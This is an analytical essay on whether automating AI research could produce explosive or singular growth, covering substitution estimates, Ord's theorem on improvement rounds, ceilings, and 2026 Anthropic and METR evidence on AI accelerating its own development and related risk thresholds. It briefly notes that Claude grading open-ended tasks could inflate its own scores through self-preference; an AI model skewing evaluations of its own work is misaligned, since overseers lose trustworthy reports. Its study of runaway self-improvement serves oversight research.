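F = (0.5K^s + 0.5L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for research, L is labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5. The table shows how much research effort rises if K stays fixed and a company adds AI researchers. The last column gives the condition for explosive growth.

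| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Ideas must get easier to find |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | λ/β above 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | λ/β above 1 |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, so fixed computing power caps research effort. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, and in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and the original condition holds.

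Davidson and Houlden assumed the middle case, with a σ of 1 and equal weights. In that case, the weights strongly affect how high λ/β must be for the feedback to sustain itself. If labour's weight is one third, as its share of costs suggests, λ/β must be above 3. Chess, linear programming, image recognition and reinforcement learning all have ratios below that.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest that computers can substitute for people. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and fitted two versions of the formula.

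The simpler version of the estimate uses the raw amount of computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power good substitutes. The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, and each of these needs more computing power as leading models grow. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

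The results conflict because a unit of computing power became cheaper, while the cost of an experiment at the scale of the best models rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, yet that number is one of the two inputs in the version that gave −0.10. In the simpler version, σ falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, with a different method of calculating computing prices.

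There is some historical evidence that raw computing power and labour are not strong complements. Computing power per researcher has changed enormously over the past decade. If the two were strong complements, the scarcer one should have held progress back severely by now, but progress has continued. This argument is much weaker if research depends on large experiments rather than raw computing power. The best models grew along with the computers, so the number of large experiments per researcher may have changed much less.

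Forethought argues that better algorithms will reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method let people train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. A fixed stock of computers could then support more and more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a company would use the same advance to train a better leading model, and an experiment comparable to that model would need as much of the company's computing power as before.

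The dispute is partly about whether small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that researchers can often learn from small models. But if experiments can always be a thousand times smaller than the leading model, a company can run a thousand times as many, and that multiple doesn't keep growing. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones.

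Forethought also expects AI researchers to find ways to do more research with the same computing power. They could catch errors before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully, stop a run once its result is clear and study each result in more depth. They could also work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which need less computing power. These savings are plausible, and a company with millions of AI researchers would have good reason to look for them. However, Forethought accepts that relying on such workarounds may slow research considerably, which is partly why it lowers its estimate of the returns to between 0.5 and 2.

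The long wait while a new model trains delays an acceleration but doesn't prevent it, as long as every run is shorter than the last. If training takes two months and efficiency then rises 30-fold, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model.

A shortage of computing power for training could be harder to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many new methods, in other words, pay off mainly on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

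C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could then make brilliant discoveries that their company had no way to use.

The pattern may partly reflect what people were looking for. Companies expected bigger computers every year, so they had good reason to develop methods that suited bigger computers. Researchers who knew their computers would stay the same might look for different methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

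### Experiments that could settle the question

More statistics on the same few companies are unlikely to resolve this, so researchers have proposed experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much this affects their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well. Doing this with people would be expensive, so a company could use AI systems as the researchers instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

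Other experiments could test whether methods discovered on small models still work on large ones. Only a few companies could run these tests at the size of the best models, because each would require as much computing power as training one of those models. Experiments could also measure how much of the past improvement came from better training data. This matters because a fixed supply of data could slow progress even if AI researchers had plenty of computing power.

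### Limits on working in parallel

Even with unlimited experiments, a company might be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. In the Jones equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If λ is 0.5 and efficiency doubles every eight months, a trillion times as many researchers would double it in 21 seconds. That is absurd, because somebody has to think of each improvement, build it and test it, and later improvements depend on the results.

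Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools can raise it. A good simulator would let a robot factory test many changes at once, for example, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents lets a project use more of them. What happens to self-improvement depends on how quickly this limit rises:

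| Growth of the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | The usual condition, λ/β above 1, still decides the matter |
| Faster than the technology itself, but slower than research effort | Growth still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating |

Under this account, returns to research above 1 are necessary for an explosion but may not be enough.

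Trammell does not think the limit will be low at first. New AI researchers need no training and can share code, notes and results immediately, so switching from people to AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

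AI could also speed up research without a larger team if AI researchers became more intelligent or better at judging which ideas to pursue. Trammell proposes measuring how much adding agents helps by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem for a fixed time. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of problems getting harder as easy ideas run out.

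### When AI pays for more computers

The bottlenecks are most severe when the stock of computers stays fixed, but successful AI companies buy more computers. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Davidson and colleagues judged feedback through chips more likely to sustain itself than feedback through software alone.

In the same invented example, more spending can make up for weak software feedback. The product there was 0.8, which is too low for the software loop to sustain itself. Suppose that a 1 percent gain in capability also raises a company's spending on computers by 0.2 percent. If computing power for training improves capability as much as better algorithms do, this adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The company also gets more computing power for experiments and AI researchers. If each extra 1 percent of this computing power speeds up algorithmic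 progress by 0.4 percent, it adds another 0.13. The total is 1.09, which is high enough for progress to sustain itself.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic feedback with feedback between fields of research. For example, better software can help people design chips, and better chips help them improve software. Suppose that a 1 percent advance in either field speeds up progress in the same field by 0.8 percent and in the other by 0.3 percent. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but when both are 1 percent more advanced, each improves 1.1 percent faster, which is enough to sustain one.

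In one paper's simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The paper also finds that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This suggests that a little automation elsewhere can matter a lot once software research needs no people. But the model is simple, and the result depends on the economy turning extra output into more research.

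That link is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. The companies can therefore buy computers well before they earn the money from their models, but these purchases could slow abruptly if investors changed their minds. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. For now, the feedback probably works much better through AI companies' budgets than through the wider economy.

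It also takes longer than software feedback, since companies have to make chips, build data centres and find enough electricity. Local opposition can add to the delay, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company waiting for a new data centre has to use the computers it already owns, so in the short run its progress still depends on whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

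## Whether growth could reach infinity in finite time, and what would stop it

Feedback strong enough to make AI progress super-exponential would not necessarily cause a singularity. In the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, it always does, because any exponent p above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. With other equations, especially those in which each improvement takes time to contribute to the next, growth can stay super-exponential forever without reaching infinity in finite time.

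### The condition for singular growth

Suppose the speed of improvement depends on the current level of the technology in any way at all, so that dA/dt = f(A). The next small gain then takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to climb from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral has a finite value, growth is singular and t* is the date of the infinity. If the integral is infinite, the technology passes every level sooner or later but never reaches infinity. (The speed f(A) must also stay above zero, or progress stops on the way.)

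Starting from 1, the integral for f(A) = A² is exactly 1, so growth is singular. For f(A) = A, it grows as log A, without limit, so exponential growth never gets to infinity. Ord's counterexample lies between the two:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises with A, so growth is super-exponential. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four.

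Two decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had found how narrow this borderline is. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that a growth rate of A times (1 + log A) gives a double exponential, but squaring the second factor makes A reach infinity in finite time. The table compares these cases, all starting from 1.

| Speed of improvement | Level at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 0.99 | At t = 3 |
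|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| A(1 + log A) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 190 million |
| A² | 2 | 10 | 100 | Infinite since t = 1 |
| A(1 + log A)² | 2.7 | 8,100 | 10^43 | Infinite since t = 1 |

Ord gives one way that AI research might follow the A log A equation. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, total output could rise as A log A. Sandberg reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument about networks. Doubling the number of people online adds only a little to the network's value for each of them, so its total value slightly more than doubles. This case would take a lot of luck, though, because if ideas get even slightly harder to find, or researchers duplicate even a little of one another's work, that will eventually outweigh the logarithm and make growth slower than exponential.

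### Improvement in rounds

Delay is a much bigger obstacle to singular growth. The equations above treat feedback as instantaneous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to build an improvement, train a model with it, test the result and put the new model to work before it helps with further research. Ord therefore treats improvement as a series of separate rounds. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then

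A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose f(A) = A² and each round takes a month. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity after one month, but the version with rounds never does, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any f, however steep, if rounds have a minimum length.

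A falling doubling time does not by itself make growth singular. In the example, the level doubles once in the first month, and the average doubling time then falls to 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18 of a month over the next three. It heads towards zero, but the level remains finite at every point in time. A calculation that fits infinitely many doublings into a few months therefore assumes that generation time, here the length of a round, also shrinks towards zero.

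Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the technology's level is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, the level can never rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many rounds. But if the lengths add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, all the rounds are over by some finite date. For any level we choose, one of those rounds takes the technology past it, so the technology passes every level before that date.

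Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, the total grows without limit, because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a month, as do the next four, the next eight, and every later group twice the size of the one before. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, the total is finite.

Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other, as two extreme cases from Ord show. A process whose nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A is not singular. A process whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A is singular.

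But the singular process is far slower over any range that could matter. If both start at 1, the non-singular process reaches a 620-digit number after four rounds, or about 2.1 units of time. The singular process takes about 63 units to reach 100 and becomes infinite after about 101. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast or dangerous it would be, because a process that never reaches infinity can still leave people far behind in a few rounds.

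### Solomonoff's example and a minimum round

Ord illustrates shrinking rounds with a simplified version of a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. As in Yudkowsky's example, the researchers run on the computers they design, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. Here the first takes two years. Since

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the rounds add up to a finite time and each one doubles the speed.

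The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), included human researchers and the cost of the machines:

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI, with the human community as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. At R = 1 and constant prices, a year's spending would buy AI equal to the whole human community. With the figure 0.173, the price of computing halves every four years when only people do the research, and every two years once AI doubles the size of the community.

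With R = 1, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the process take less than five times as long because most of the growth near the end comes from cheaper computers.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He was unsure whether the cost of computing could keep falling, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still thought the scientific community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

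When Yudkowsky posted an early version of his series to a mailing list, Hanson (1996) raised a different objection, that computing power is not the same as intelligence.

Ord's theorem raises another problem, even if Hanson's objection fails. Designers who think faster may need less time to design a faster chip, but people or robots still have to make it, so each round of improvement might have a minimum length, such as three months.

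| Years elapsed | Computing speed with no minimum | With a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The minimum generation time prevents a singularity, but growth continues exponentially at eight times the original pace. If the minimum were a week, there would still be no singularity, but speed would double 52 times a year, which might be too fast for people to manage.

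What remains also depends on how much each round adds. At the minimum length, a fixed gain per round produces growth in a straight line, and a fixed percentage gain produces exponential growth. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential, as in the example that went from 1 to 3,263,442 in five rounds. (Burtsev's model has a fixed delay as well, which is why it limits how fast an extra gain can grow.)

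Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. It might take decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to improve the main stage of a model's training, and seconds to revise an agent's harness. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they do little to weaken his argument. An agent that kept rewriting its harness without changing the model inside would probably soon run out of useful changes. This fits the self-improvement experiments, where the gains usually faded after a few rounds. Ord's view is still a judgement about AI research, not part of the theorem, and nobody has measured how short a complete round could become.

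### Kinds of ceiling

Progress could also stop because AI reaches a level it cannot exceed. Adding such a ceiling to a singular equation shows which of its predictions survive. Suppose that

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000)

The factor in brackets is close to 1 at first and falls to zero as A approaches 1,000. Without it, A would rise from 1 and reach infinity at t = 1. With it, A is about 184 at t = 1 and passes 900 at about t = 1.01. So the original equation predicts very well when the surge will happen, but not how high A will go.

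Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some unfair games and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it would reach this limit and produce something close to a perfectly rational mind.

Other limits could stop it much earlier. One is the amount of intelligence that a given quantity of matter and energy can support. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so a much larger mind might be possible, but it would take a very long time to build. Sandberg points out that even at the speed of light, the reachable volume of space grows only with the cube of time, so resources cannot keep growing exponentially. He also cites a limit on stored information, around 10^43 bits for a system of one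 kilogram and one metre. Both limits are so high that they would hardly affect the first years of a takeoff.

The limits of present methods are probably much closer. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. AI could get past these limits by inventing a new kind of chip or a new approach to learning, but that might require much longer rounds of research. Davidson and Houlden are guessing at a limit of this kind when they cap software gains at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

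A lack of training data could limit progress more in some areas than in others, leading to the narrow kind of progress that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Little training data is available for knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on a particular workplace. Finally, progress might stall well below any of these limits because the AI that began the process had a flaw, or because the system became too large and complicated to improve.

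Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. Knowing that growth must stop somewhere gives no reason to expect it to stop near the human level or near perfection.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling in a sequence of four phases, numbered from zero. In the invented example below, each round doubles the level of AI and at first takes eight months. Once AI begins to help, each round takes 20 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

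| Phase | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the research, and growth is exponential | One doubling every eight months |
| 1 | AI shortens the rounds, and growth is super-exponential | Ten doublings in 36 months |
| 2 | The rounds are as short as they can get, and growth is a faster exponential | One doubling a month |
| 3 | AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau | Each doubling takes longer, then doublings stop |

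With no minimum round length, the example would reach infinity 40 months after AI began to help. With the minimum, AI improves about 16,000-fold in those 40 months, compared with 32-fold, or five doublings, at the old pace. An observer could fit a singular equation to the data during phase 1, and it would work well until the rounds stopped getting shorter.

Ord finds this sequence plausible but does not claim to have shown that it will happen. The second phase is the most doubtful, since it requires every round to keep producing the same percentage gain. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the gain per round shrinks. Growth could then start to slow soon after the rounds reached their minimum length, or before.

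The first phase could be dangerous even without super-exponential growth. A steady tenfold speed-up would give people a decade's worth of AI progress to deal with every year.

### What measurements could show

Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on how fast AI improves at every level, however high, so no finite set of data can settle the question. Suppose that AI at level A improves at a speed of A until it reaches level 1,000, and at a speed of A²/1,000 after that. Starting from level 1, its growth would be exponential for 6.9 units of time, and it would reach infinity one unit later. If the speed is instead A² up to level 1,000 and 1,000A after that, growth looks singular until t = 0.999, but then becomes exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time.

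Rising growth rates are not enough to produce a singularity either. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise roughly 1,300-fold in the first year but would never reach infinity in finite time. Even a quantity that has fit a singular curve well can stop following it. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which according to Sandberg has departed from the curve since 1970.

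The problem is worse in practice, because measures of AI ability are noisy and small differences near a threshold can change the long-run result completely. Ord still sees value in measuring, since an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for a runaway and one below 1 is evidence against it. But he would also want to know whether the exponent was rising or falling, and how far and how quickly generation time could shrink. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

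The growth rate also depends on how intelligence is measured. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, made much the same comparison with chess as Thorstad. It argued that if intelligence, I, improved at a rate proportional to log I, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly. But if I is, like a chess rating, the logarithm of some underlying strength S, then S would grow at a rate proportional to S log(log S), which makes its growth faster than exponential.

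The process is not singular on either scale. A quantity goes to infinity at a certain date if and only if its logarithm does. The choice of scale therefore matters less to whether growth is singular than to whether it is exponential.

This agreement breaks down when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in every 100 hours of work, and the number falls by one each month. The average time between errors is 10 hours at first, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. This is the singular curve from the growth equation with an exponent of 2, even though the number of errors has only fallen in a straight line to zero.

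METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete, have the same property. An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI could do tasks of the kind in the test perfectly, whatever their length. It might still be worse than people at creative work, at learning on the job or at learning from a few examples. Other AI systems might also do the same tasks much more cheaply, or solve much harder ones. (In practice, METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, so the test cannot measure arbitrarily long horizons.)

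Physicists make a similar distinction. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained one infinity at the edge and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came from the choice of coordinates. The one at the centre remained when they changed the coordinates.

Algorithmic efficiency could be misleading in the same way. Even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce an AI that excels at work whose results are hard to check, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Models in which efficiency reaches infinity describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and it would take a separate argument to show that intelligence would explode too.

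### A test based on operating data

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about measurement. They want AI companies and regulators to use records of power, data transfer and benchmark scores to detect a possible singularity or rule one out. Their basic condition is close to the growth equation. If capability I always improves at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

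T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting level. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, no infinity occurs. For other equations they use the same integral as Ord.

They also calculate a total exponent, which adds the effect of better algorithms to the effects of the extra computing power, data and energy that a more capable AI helps to obtain. Growth can reach infinity in finite time if this total stays above 1 and no physical limit stops it. They do not expect investment alone to grow without bound in finite time, because capital grows at most exponentially if companies can borrow only in proportion to their capital and chips and power cost more as demand rises.

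The physical limits enter through a second condition:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

The term φ(t) is the rate at which a facility can process information. Whichever is scarcest out of power, memory bandwidth and other data transfer sets this rate. Φ(I) is how much a given amount of processing improves an AI of capability I. If φ(t) is limited and the integral of 1/Φ(I) is infinite, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time.

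A cap on power is therefore not enough by itself to stop capability from reaching infinity. If Φ(I) grew as I², capability could become infinite even with constant power, because each unit of processing would achieve more and more. The most basic physical limit is also very loose. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase up to about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, at that rate it would take about half a minute to do the 10^28 calculations that Davidson and Houlden assumed for training the first fully automated researchers.

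Jafari and colleagues differ from Ord most in how they treat the rounds of improvement. They start with separate rounds, then let the time between them shrink to zero to get a continuous equation. That assumes away the main obstacle in Ord's theorem. A company could meet their condition for a singularity at every level it had measured and still not be heading for one, because each new model took at least a week to train.

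Their statistical test also has the opposite weakness. It estimates p over a period by comparing changes in the speed of improvement with changes in capability. They would "certify" that growth is not singular if p stayed at or below 1 and the physical condition held. But as in the example that looked exponential up to level 1,000, this result would cover only the levels already reached, unless the same relationship continued beyond them.

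The test also depends on where the capability scale puts zero. Suppose a score starts at 1 and grows as e^t, so that p is 1. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing about the AI, but the score now starts at 6. At that point, a 1 percent rise in the score, or 0.06, goes with a 6 percent rise in the speed of improvement, so the test gives p = 6 and ordinary exponential growth looks explosive. Jafari and colleagues try to avoid such problems by using a standard scale based on how far an AI's error rate is above the lowest possible rate. But the error rate cannot fall below that minimum, so capability on this scale has a maximum and cannot become infinite.

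## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research now, though those measurements can't settle whether AI progress would ever reach infinity. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which published figures about its own work in 2026 and later let METR examine its internal data.

### Anthropic's figures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports large changes in what its AI model, Claude, does for its staff:

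| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | A few percent (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
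| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The speed-up figures come from a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and tries to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

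For the test of next steps, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The rise in the score from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than the 64 percent itself. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, that score doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Claude also judged the open-ended tasks, so a preference for its own way of working could inflate both sets of scores.

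Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, finding out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

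It is hard to say how much these changes speed up research as a whole. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, the rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple version of such a calculation, coding has a weight of one third in research, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

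The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the median answer among 130 research staff in March 2026, has a similar problem. Taken literally, it means AI helps as much as if everyone could do four hours of work in every hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges a gain of that size very unlikely. People may instead be counting work that they would never have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend that long on them.

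### Two risk reports

Anthropic also discusses automated research in its risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. It thought that Anthropic's staff survey was too small, with poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the most important areas.

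By August, Anthropic's position had changed. In a new report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

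The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

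### METR's assessment

METR published a separate assessment of the acceleration itself on the same day, November 5. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies that build it. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from these companies, though they give it free access to their models.

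Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models, but they saw the models' scores and the dates on which most Anthropic staff had begun to use them, which let METR place them on the same timeline as publicly known models.

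METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. It compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
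| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. The index has no natural unit, and the value of passing a new test depends on how much harder it is than the tests that earlier models passed. METR got the wider range by changing its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well as the main one. At the bottom of that range, progress would have hardly accelerated.

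The figure of 1.4 for all developers raises a different doubt. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models might have scores that are too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The ratio depends heavily on the earlier pace, since a gain of 16 points in a year is 1.9 times a pace of 8.4 points but only 1.4 times a pace of 11.4.

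The data could also reflect one large jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support that interpretation, with the jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make it less likely because they continue the steeper line. The newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

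METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks with results people can check. This qualification matters because, according to a separate note listed in METR's *Notes*, roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard programming test would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers.

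### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It published no calculation for this figure, which it reached partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that training compute was not responsible for the acceleration, because growth in compute had not sped up enough. For late 2025, METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest of these. By October 2026, METR thought AI had become the main cause.

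The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic had METR remove its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

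One rival explanation is a change in how companies train their models. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were probably driving it. These models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so part of the change could come from the switch to these models. However, they were common well before October 2025, which makes it harder to attribute all of the later rise to them.

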